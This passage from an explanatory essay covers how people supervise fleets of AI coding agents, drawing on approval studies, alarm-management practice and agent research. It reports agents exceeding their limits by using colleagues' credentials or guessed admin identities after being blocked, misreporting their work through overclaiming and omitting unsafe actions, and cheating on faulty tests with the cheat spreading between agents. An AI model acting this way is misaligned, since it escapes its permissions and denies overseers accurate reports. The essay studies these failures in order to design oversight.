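But the 39% does not prove that people are better at finding danger in a plan. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have thought of something to add. To test whether people notice danger, researchers would have to put a dangerous step into some plans and count how many people object, as the vendor did with commands.

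Part of the gap may also arise because a plan covers many actions, and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. If a user rejects each action 3% of the time and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one rejection among *n* actions is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 39% for sixteen actions. People could therefore reject plans thirteen times as often as commands even if they examined plans no more closely.

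Agents can also depart from an agreed plan, a common complaint in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that experienced developers nevertheless tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. So something has to check the work against the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Those two approvals are enough when the only lasting result is code, but a review at the end comes too late to save a database table that the agent deleted along the way.

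### Dividing the decisions

The engineer with twenty agents could divide the decisions like this.

| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send passwords or customer data outside the company | A fixed rule forbids it | Nobody can get the data back |
| Read files or edit code within the project | The action runs without a check | The engineer can restore earlier versions |
| Run most other commands | The classifier | There are too many for a person to check properly |
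| Delete a database table or change a live system | The engineer | The harm could be large and permanent |
| Carry on after several blocked actions | The engineer | The agent may have misunderstood its task |

Similarly, Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation can add its own prohibitions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, rules that deny the use of a tool apply even in the setting that skips the other checks.

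The organisation should probably write the prohibitions itself, because individual users are reluctant to. Yan asked a third group to set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. This choice only postpones the decision until the person is busy, even though it looks cautious. They then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about, so the group blocked only about 40% of all excessive actions, less than either of the other groups. Only 10 of 35 people forbade the assistant to read private information. Doing so would not have hindered the day's task, which never required that information, but they could not have known this in advance.

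Anthropic's classifier usually doesn't need to review reading files or editing code within the project, but it decides on most other actions. Anthropic gives it the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but leaves out the agent's messages so that a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision. Anthropic also leaves out the results of earlier actions. Adding both the messages and the results made the classifier worse at catching agents that went too far. For a person, an explanation may be the only practical way to understand a command, though it can also persuade them to approve it.

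When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the refusal. That usually lets the work continue, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent looking for another route after a refusal can seem to overreach if the user objected to the whole idea and not just to one command. Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops.

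Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance if false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of actions. They more likely mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the rules don't suit the task. Twenty blocks in a session are less informative, because a very long session of 5,000 acceptable actions would produce about twenty false alarms.

Going back to manual approval returns the decisions to the kind of reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the supervisor at least learns that something unusual has happened. It would probably help to show the blocked actions together and ask whether the task should continue, before asking about the next command.

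OpenAI requires review only when an agent asks to act beyond its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work without affecting anything outside. Those requests used to go to the user, but a separate agent now reviews them (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The user still decides which apps Codex may operate on their computer, according to OpenAI's documentation.

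For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Developers seem to want this, since 65% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed would like an agent to check with them before it changes critical, live or security-sensitive code. But manual review is better than the classifier only if the reviewer is careful. The experiment gives no reason to expect careful review in response to an ordinary prompt, so the engineer should set aside time for these decisions and look at evidence beyond the command.

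### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving every action before Anthropic changed the default. Its early 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

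Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor their agents and step in when necessary. Other explanations it offers are that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that the old default pushed newcomers towards approving each action, whatever their preference. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the result. A lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may have to redo much of the work.

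Most interruptions probably have little to do with preventing harm. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who interrupts for these reasons is paying attention to the work but might still miss a dangerous command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add more safeguards to compensate, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

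The habit may also be hard to maintain with a large fleet. A typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch with one agent, but someone supervising twenty is looking elsewhere during most turns. Many interruptions would therefore have to begin with a flag from the agent or a monitor. Claude Code does stop to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

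### Amazon's case and the case for redesign

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has drawn a similar conclusion about asking people to approve every action. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he argues that people start well, then do "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms.

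Amazon instead keeps a person responsible for the whole workflow without asking them to approve every step. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the employee who deployed the agent is responsible. The company also limits what agents can do, with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine adds that agents behave much better when told why an action is forbidden, because otherwise they may look for another way to do the same damage.

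Being responsible for their agents gives employees a reason to set them up carefully, but it doesn't help them notice a mistake in time. Amazon has added human review where the stakes are high. Wharton business school reports that it introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident that led to lost orders. This is compatible with Brandwine's argument, since reviewing a complete change requires a broader judgment than approving each command.

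Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people approve prompts without paying much attention, but blame how developers and employers have designed the work. Agents present their activity in whatever form suits the system, and the person has to interpret it while trying to finish a job. Mitchell and colleagues would design the agent around what the person needs in order to judge. They want developers to specify what an agent may do without approval, use automated checks for anything that needs no judgement, and let people review a complete unit of work. For the remaining decisions, they propose deliberate obstacles, such as making reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

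They also recommend that employers schedule breaks for reviewers, stop rewarding them for the volume of output they approve, and avoid choosing a reviewer who benefits from the approval. The engineer with twenty agents does benefit, because every refusal delays the engineer's own work. Amazon's approach has the same weakness if the employee who deploys an agent is also the only one who checks it.

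Mitchell and colleagues also see a danger in using approvals to train agents. If developers count each approval as a success, a tired reviewer who accepts confident summaries will teach the agent to write more of them. With a 97% approval rate, most of the training signal could come from reviewers who barely looked at what they approved.

The paper considers the objection that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem. It responds that people rarely examine every detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can lead the reviewer to settle on an opinion too early. It acknowledges that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and does not test the proposed combination on people who supervise agents. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether the combination works either, because it compared a classifier with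 ordinary prompts, not with the kind of review the paper recommends.

Both Amazon and Mitchell and colleagues would take routine decisions away from the supervisor. They differ mainly over how much to do afterwards to support the supervisor's judgement. The two approaches may need to be combined because of the load budget. A supervisor who receives sixty requests an hour can't spend ten minutes on each, writing down an opinion and consulting the database's records. If the classifier handles all but four, the supervisor has just enough time to review the rest this way.

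## Ranking the flags that remain

Even if a classifier leaves the engineer only four decisions an hour, two of them may arrive in the same minute. Without a ranking, the engineer will often start with whichever flag is at the top of the screen. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that, without priorities, analysts spend as much effort on a minor anomaly as on a critical failure. A priority determines which of several competing flags comes first, but not whether an event deserved a flag at all.

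### Severity and time left

Control rooms base an alarm's priority on how bad the consequences would be and how long the operator has to prevent them. These are the criteria in the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), guidance from Norway's offshore regulator. Only consequences the operator can prevent count. An alarm that sets off an automatic shutdown leaves the operator no time to act, so it is a poor candidate for high priority however serious the cause.

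Many plants put the two factors in a table. The engineering dissertation *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016) describes one company's table, which has three ordinary priorities and a "critical" level reserved for cases such as a confirmed fire. If a consequence is too severe for the table, or the operator couldn't respond in time, the company's engineers must reassess the design.

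The severity of an agent's action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it and whether its effects reach beyond the user's own systems. The time left is the time until the harm occurs or gets much worse. A company could combine them like this.

| Effect of the action | Harm within minutes | Harm within hours | Harm later, or action on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and reaches beyond the user's systems | High | High | Medium |
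| Permanent or reaches beyond the user's systems | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reversible and stays within the user's systems | Medium | Low | Low |

An agent that is emailing wrong invoices to customers gets high priority, because nobody can recall the emails and more go out every minute. A changed password setting on a test system gets low priority. The request to delete a database table gets medium priority, since the deletion would be permanent but can't happen until the engineer answers. Waiting only holds up the agent, whereas in a refinery a problem usually grows while the operator is busy elsewhere. Priority therefore shouldn't determine how carefully the engineer looks, since a deletion that can wait an hour may still deserve ten minutes of review.

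Actions that give someone else lasting access would belong in the top row of the table above. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level severity scale for agents' actions. It ranks giving lasting access above a single effect on an outsider, such as an unwanted email, and ranks both above permanent damage to the user's own files. It makes sense to rank lasting access highest of the three because a person who has it can do further harm without the agent taking another step.

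Whether an action is reversible can be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action counts as fully restorable only if somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message does not fully restore the earlier state, because its readers may remember it.

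An undo procedure can also do damage. After an agent had edited files, Waghmare and Sufi restored them from saved copies. In all eight trials where someone else had changed the file in the meantime, restoring the whole file erased that person's work. The test files were simple and artificial, but people who share files with agents could easily run into the same problem.

A tool's name is a poor guide to severity because the same tool can do harmless and harmful things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) gives the example of a bulk deletion with and without a filter. A company therefore has to rate the whole command, including its scope and any recipient.

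### Keeping high priority rare

The usual target is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate explains that each level should be roughly a fifth as common as the one below it, and recommends no more than four levels. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010), a vendor's summary of ISA-18.2, puts less than 1% of alarms in the top level when there are four. If 21 flags an hour reach the engineer, the usual target would make about 17 of them low priority, three medium and one high.

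High priority has to be rare because it is meant to narrow the search. Suppose one of 100 flags is a real emergency and is marked high priority. If five flags are marked high priority and the engineer opens those in random order, the emergency will be the third one opened, on average. If 87 are marked high priority, the same share as at Milford Haven, it will be the 44th. At two minutes per flag, the engineer will finish reviewing the emergency after an average of 6 minutes in the first case and 88 in the second.

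Information theory has a formula for this idea. If a share *p* of flags has a label, seeing it on a flag conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A label on 5% of flags conveys 4.3 bits, while one on 87% conveys only 0.2. The label must also go to the right flags, since the engineer would learn nothing about danger from labels on five flags chosen at random.

Many plants miss the target by a wide margin. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives actual shares of 25% low, 40% medium and 35% high. These figures come from a vendor, Matrikon, and are identical for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, which suggests they are a rough overall estimate. Guy's more detailed records cover 32,033 alarms at an oil and gas company in early 2016. High-priority alarms averaged between 25% and 37% of the daily total, depending on the month, but four alarms accounted for 74%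 of all activations and may have distorted the shares.

These figures are snapshots, so they can't show whether priorities rose over time. VanCamp gives reasons they might. Engineers leave default settings in place, or use priority to label the type of problem, such as environmental or financial. They also imagine long chains of failures, in which the operator's response fails, then the protective system, and then someone makes another mistake. By that reasoning, installing a software package could lead to a stolen password and then a stolen customer database, so every installation would be high priority. VanCamp advises rating the direct consequence instead.

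The 80/15/5 split, which VanCamp calls "conventional wisdom", is safer as a check on past records than as a quota, because if a stolen password let outsiders into every agent's files, most flags that hour might deserve high priority. In VanCamp's sample report, action is needed when more than 15% of alarms are high priority or fewer than 50% are low priority. A company could apply similar limits to a month of flags and, if the flags fall outside them, look for the rules responsible.

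### Who should set the priority

If agents set the priority of their own flags, each would do so seeing only its own task. An agent whose build has failed may correctly report that it can't continue, without knowing that another agent is emailing customers. Several agents can also create a danger together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that a group of agents can carry out actions that no single member could. One agent might export customer records, a second put them into a report and a third send the report to a supplier. The work would look like a routine internal task to the first two.

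Agents may also rate their flags on different scales, as Turan's cautious and pragmatic model reviewers did. In one fleet, the cautious reviewer's flags would tend to rank above the other's, whatever the real danger. An agent that claims urgency also gets a quicker answer, so training that rewards fast completion could encourage agents to exaggerate.

A similar problem arises when risk information comes from the tool itself. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings with the safety hints supplied with tools, and the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. Either set could be wrong. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance, agreed with 75 and judged that another 67 understated how hard the tool's effects were to undo.

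*L3M* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, therefore computes a tool's risk tier from what the tool can do. A tool may declare its effects harder to undo than the system assumes, but never easier. With priorities, a company would also have to guard against agents exaggerating. Agents should supply facts that something else can check, such as a deadline or an email's recipient, and leave the ranking to a process that covers the whole fleet.

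Fixed rules, such as the severity-and-time table, are the simplest way to rank the remaining flags. Supervisors can learn them and auditors can check them. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants written rules that apply consistently across every system an operator uses. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay based its alarm priorities on its company-wide risk criteria so that everyone would judge consequences the same way.

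But rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence had removed an agent's email tool, and the agent leaked information by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. A rule that prioritised outgoing emails would have missed this. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unknown tool as irreversible, which is a safe default but could fill the high-priority list whenever a company adds new tools.

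A common scoring model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Owiredu-Ashley gave three models from different companies the same written scale and descriptions of 188 test episodes. Their scores exactly matched a rule-based program's in 86% to 97% of cases. Half the episodes contained no harm, which probably made agreement easier. Still, the shared scale may explain much of the difference from Turan's test, where the instructions made the labels diverge.

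The models tended to score too high, which over time would inflate priorities. None of them recognised chains of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending a file to an attacker and then deleting the original. A scoring system can count steps that have already happened and still follow VanCamp's advice to ignore long chains of consequences, because it doesn't have to predict further steps. It also needs to account for how soon a problem is due. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* multiplies severity, probability and exposure, which could give the same score to a problem due in five minutes and one due next week.

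Supervisors have information that rules and models lack. For example, they may know that a customer will see the test system at three o'clock. But the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate says only authorised staff such as process engineers, not operators, should be able to change alarm priorities. A tired operator might otherwise lower the priority of whichever alarm is most annoying. Someone who supervises coding agents may have no process engineer to ask, so strictly banning them from changing priorities could be impractical.

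It seems best to combine fixed rules, which would set a minimum priority for the most serious actions, with a scoring model that would rank everything else. The supervisor could raise any priority, or lower one for the rest of the day as long as it stayed above the minimum. Siemens recommends recording who made each change, along with the old and new values. This record would show whether supervisors were gradually silencing a useful flag.

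### Ranking by the cost of delay

Three priority levels still leave the engineer with seventeen low-priority flags in no particular order. Queueing theory offers a more precise rule, often called the cμ rule. It requires two estimates for each flag, the cost of each minute's delay and the number of minutes a review will take. The supervisor starts with the flag that has the highest score:

Score = cost of delay per minute ÷ review minutes

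Suppose three flags are waiting, with costs in dollars.

| Flag | Cost of delay per minute | Review minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is sending wrong invoices | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| An agent is stuck and running up cloud charges | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| An agent is waiting to install a package | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each problem costs money until its review ends. If the engineer reviews the stuck agent first, that review ends after 1 minute, and the problem costs $30. The invoice review ends at 11 minutes and the package review at 16 minutes, so those problems cost $1,100 and $80, bringing the total to $1,210. If the engineer reviews the invoices first, then the stuck agent and the package, the problems cost $1,000, $330 and $80, for a total of $1,410.

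The difference comes from the delay each flag adds to the other. Reviewing the stuck agent first delays the invoices by 1 minute, which costs $100. Reviewing the invoices first delays the stuck agent by 10 minutes, which costs $300. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring flags in the queue, so repeatedly swapping neighbours when the lower score comes first produces the cheapest order. This assumes that all the flags are already waiting, that costs grow steadily and that the supervisor finishes each review before starting another.

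Following the severity-and-time table would put the invoices first and cost an extra $200. That is a modest cost for a simpler system, especially when the dollar figures are guesses. A supervisor could avoid much of that cost by following the table but first handling anything urgent that takes only a minute.

The estimated harm from delaying a review should include only harm that the review could prevent. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested this idea on a related problem, choosing which AI answers to check when reviewers have time for only 20% of them. One method ranked answers by the risk of error, and another also considered how much a review was likely to help. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But on a measure of the error remaining after review, where lower is better, the second method scored 0.716 and the first 0.881. The errors were planted, so the size of the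 gain may differ with real ones.

### Deadlines, uncertain costs and neglected flags

The rule can fail when missing a deadline causes harm all at once. Suppose the third flag instead concerns a report that will go to a customer automatically in seven minutes. Its review still takes 5 minutes and its delay still costs $5 a minute, but missing the deadline would cause additional harm. A supervisor following the rule would review it last and finish nine minutes too late. Reviewing it second would meet the deadline but raise the cost of delay from $1,210 to $1,660, which is worthwhile only if the additional harm would cost more than $450.

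It is usually better to hold the report until someone has checked it, because that removes the deadline. Pausing can help with the invoices too. If stopping the agent takes the engineer a minute, that step scores 100 and should come first. Since no more invoices will go out, the engineer can then deal with the other two flags before finding out what went wrong.

Costs are also uncertain, but rough estimates are often good enough. In the original example, the invoices should come first only if they cost more than $300 a minute, so the true cost could be nearly three times the engineer's estimate without changing the order. A company could therefore use a few broad cost bands.

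*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) suggests a way to handle cases that are harder to rank. Three models rate each tool's risk from 1 to 5, and a person reviews the case if their ratings are at least two points apart. If a company does this when it adds a tool, the supervisor doesn't have to decide how risky the tool is during a busy hour. The models can agree and still be wrong, though, since Owiredu-Ashley's three models all missed the same chains. Review times can also be hard to predict, so a supervisor might spend a minute on a flag and then decide whether to continue or put it back in the queue.

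Finally, the engineer may never review a low-ranked flag. Suppose the engineer spends 10 minutes on one high-priority flag and 5 minutes on each of three medium ones. This leaves 17 of the 42 minutes in the load budget, or one minute for each of the 17 low-priority flags. If one more high-priority flag arrives, only 7 minutes remain and 10 low-priority flags carry over. If this happened every hour, 80 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, and one of them might be a serious problem that was scored too low.

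Some systems raise a flag's priority as it gets older, but this would eventually fill the high-priority list with old, trivial flags. The supervisor can avoid that by instead setting aside five minutes an hour for the oldest low-priority flags. Approval prompts that go unanswered could also expire and count as refusals, so that the agent looks for another approach or stops. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

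## Grouping related flags and handling a flood

Ranking puts flags in order, but the supervisor still opens them one at a time, which is slow when hundreds of flags have the same cause.

Suppose the engineer now supervises forty agents that all sign in to their tools through one login service. The service fails, and within five minutes the agents raise 400 flags. In 397 of them, an agent reports that it can't log in and is waiting or trying again. In the other three, an agent is trying credentials that belong to someone else. At two minutes each, the 400 flags would take more than thirteen hours to review. If the engineer had time for only twenty and picked them at random, the chance of opening at least one of the three would be about 14%.

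The numbers are invented, but some agents do behave this way. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI model simulate what happened next. In one scenario, the agent's own credential stopped working, but a colleague's was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. Some agents never found it, so the rate must be higher among those that did. At these rates, the chance that at least one of forty agents acting independently would use it is between 33% and 92%.

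Agents seem to guess an identity more often than they use a credential they come across. In one scenario from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents lacked permission to delete a log, and in 127 of 288 trials they tried again under an identity they had guessed, such as "admin" or "root". Elsewhere in the study, an administrator's credential appeared in front of the agent in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24, all involving two small models.

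### Merging repeats and finding a common cause

The simplest method is to merge repeats. An agent that tries to log in every thirty seconds raises ten flags in five minutes. The engineer could see these as one entry with a counter. In the example, this would leave forty entries for the outage and three for the other credentials, or about an hour and a half of work.

A counter can hide a change partway through a series of flags. If an agent's login failed nine times with its own credential and the tenth time with a colleague's, "login failed, 10 times" omits the change of credential, which is the most important fact. The system should therefore merge flags only if the agent, action, target and credential all match.

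Tracing flags to a common cause saves much more time. The documentation for Prometheus Alertmanager, a program that sorts and routes alerts from computer systems, describes a similar case. When a network fails, hundreds of copies of a program may lose their connection to a database, and Alertmanager combines the resulting alerts into a single notification.

But flags with different causes can look alike. During a login outage, one agent may be unable to log in because a colleague withdrew its access after it did something suspicious. Its flag would have the same wording as those caused by the outage and would go unnoticed among them. The login service's records could distinguish the two cases, because they show when the service failed and whether someone had already blocked that agent.

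Some systems stop sending related alerts once they detect the cause. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, gives the example of a failed server, where one alert about the server replaces the alerts for every service running on it. Grafana also warns that careless rules of this kind "can silently suppress alerts". The risk is greater with agents, because an agent that can't log in may look for another way in, where an ordinary program would usually just fail.

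### Suppressing, shelving and digests

Some flags are expected given the current state of the system. If the company takes the login service down for maintenance from ten to eleven, the engineer learns nothing new from failed logins during that hour. A system with access to the maintenance schedule can record them without showing them.

This works only while the system's information about its own state is correct. If the maintenance ends at eleven but nobody updates the setting, the system will hide real failures for the rest of the day. The setting should therefore expire automatically. The rule should also cover only failed logins with the agent's own credential, since maintenance doesn't explain why an agent would use someone else's.

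Shelving lets the supervisor temporarily hide a flag. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of a shelved alarm includes a control, such as a time limit, that brings it back. The engineer might shelve the login failures for thirty minutes while a colleague repairs the service. This prevents repeated interruptions about a known problem, but the problem may get worse while the flags are hidden. If the engineer shelves everything that mentions a failed login, and an agent tries a colleague's password five minutes later, the flag for that attempt will stay hidden for another twenty-five minutes.

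A digest collects flags and delivers them together at a set interval, such as every hour, so the engineer can read twenty progress reports in one sitting instead of stopping work twenty times. However, a flag that arrives at a random moment waits an average of thirty minutes for an hourly digest, and sometimes nearly sixty, so only flags that can safely wait the full hour belong in it. The system should also merge repeats before it compiles the digest, because a digest with 397 lines about the login service would probably get no more attention than 397 separate flags.

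### Summaries by a coordinating agent

A coordinating agent reads the other agents' flags and logs and writes a short account for the supervisor. This could save more reading than any other method. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. At five tokens a second, roughly an adult's reading speed, 100,000 tokens would take about five and a half hours to read.

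Agents' accounts of their work are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated the agent's success.

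Agents also claim to have read things they haven't, which would be a serious fault in a coordinator. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough for them to process in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, the agent's report either claimed to cover everything or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

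In a further experiment with six models, more reviews covered every file when the main agent had to divide the work among subagents. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a few dozen short flags.

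Omissions are harder for a supervisor to notice than false claims. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, one final report left out four setbacks that the agent had recorded in its log. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a refused permission, in 2,000 runs. In 65% of the runs, the agent took an unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as bypassing an access restriction or emailing a stranger. The agents mentioned only about half of these actions in their final reports. A coordinator that reads reports but not logs would miss the rest.

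Even an accurate log can mislead a coordinator through its wording. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra removed a deliberate protection from a file and described the step as restoring permission to write to it, which would have looked like a routine repair to someone reading the log. If one of the three agents in the example wrote "restored access" after using a colleague's password, a coordinator could easily count it among the agents that had recovered.

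All of these studies tested agents' accounts of their own work. A coordinator has less of its own work to overstate, so it may do better, but it also inherits any errors in the reports it reads. Its summary can still be useful if something else checks it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. That was about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

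A fixed program should also count the flags and list the exceptions, so that the engineer doesn't depend on the coordinator to find them. The coordinator can then explain what probably happened, linking each statement to the flags behind it. A report that it read only 250 of the 400 flags is more believable than a report that it read them all. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

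### One incident and three exceptions

The engineer's view of the outage depends on which of these rules the system uses.

| Grouping rule | Entries | Review time at 2 minutes each | Where the three credential flags appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | Scattered among 397 others |
| Merge each agent's identical flags | 43 | 86 minutes | Separate, among forty others |
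| Group everything that mentions a failed login | 1 | 2 minutes | Hidden inside the one entry |
| Group by cause and by what the agent did next | 4 | 8 minutes | Separate, beside one entry for the outage |

Grouping flags by wording is the most dangerous method, though it looks the most efficient. A flag might begin "Login failed" and end "trying another available credential". It has the same cause as the other 397 flags, so any rule based only on cause will group it with them.

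The good rule adds a flag to the incident only if the login service's records confirm the outage, the agent's problem began after the service failed, and the agent then responded in an expected way. Here the expected responses are waiting, stopping or retrying with its own credential. A flag for any other response stays separate. Listing the expected responses is safer than listing the dangerous ones, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might try. Some unlisted responses will be harmless, such as switching to a task that needs no login, and the engineer can add each one to the list after seeing it once.

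The incident entry should count agents as well as flags. "Forty agents affected, 37 waiting, 3 trying other credentials" accounts for the whole fleet. If the numbers add up to only 38, the missing two may be doing work that doesn't need the login service or may have found another way in without raising a flag. In tests by Jha and colleagues, agents left about half of their unsafe actions out of their reports, so a monitor should also search the access records of other systems for agents using credentials that aren't theirs.

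### Why agents fail together

Forty agents that can't log in may react much more alike than forty employees would, particularly if the agents run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That choice was harmless, but agents may also converge on a harmful one. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different tasks and histories and often different models.

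Correlated mistakes also make agreement between agents less informative. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents on the same model answer the same forecasting questions. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.68. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

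Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation. Ten agents provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. With the same correlation, forty would provide about as much as 1.5, so if all forty blamed the login service, the engineer would have little more evidence than if one did. The service's own status record would be much better evidence.

Using several models helps somewhat. In the forecasting study, the correlation fell to 0.40 when the agents ran on different models, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share mistakes, especially if they come from the same company, and concluded that mixing them does not fully solve the problem. Shared mistakes also limit how well one agent can check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points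 out that agents on the same model can all fail at once on the same input.

Shared tools are another cause, as in the login outage, and the agents' response can make the problem worse. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity. They sent automatic requests as often as thirty times a second, and in one run the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Forty agents that keep retrying could similarly prevent a login service from recovering.

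Shared instructions can also cause agents to fail together, because a badly worded sentence reaches every agent. One experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect of telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Although the instructions always forbade cheating, 30 of 68 agents cheated to pass a test when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

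### How cheating spreads between agents

That experiment was one of 17, which together covered 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

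Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record gives agents a method as well as permission, since correct code fails the test and the cheat passes it.

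The habit could also carry over to another task. Within one continuous session, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

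Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most experiments. It is unknown whether agents would also copy the use of a colleague's password. Still, the engineer has good reason to deal with the three exceptions quickly. If one of the agents gets in and records its method in a shared log, the other 37 will have a reason to copy it and instructions for doing so. Refusing the three agents' requests would leave the method in the log for others to read. Hiding it from the agents while keeping a copy for investigators might work better, though Vaid leaves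 that for future research.

### Recognising a flood

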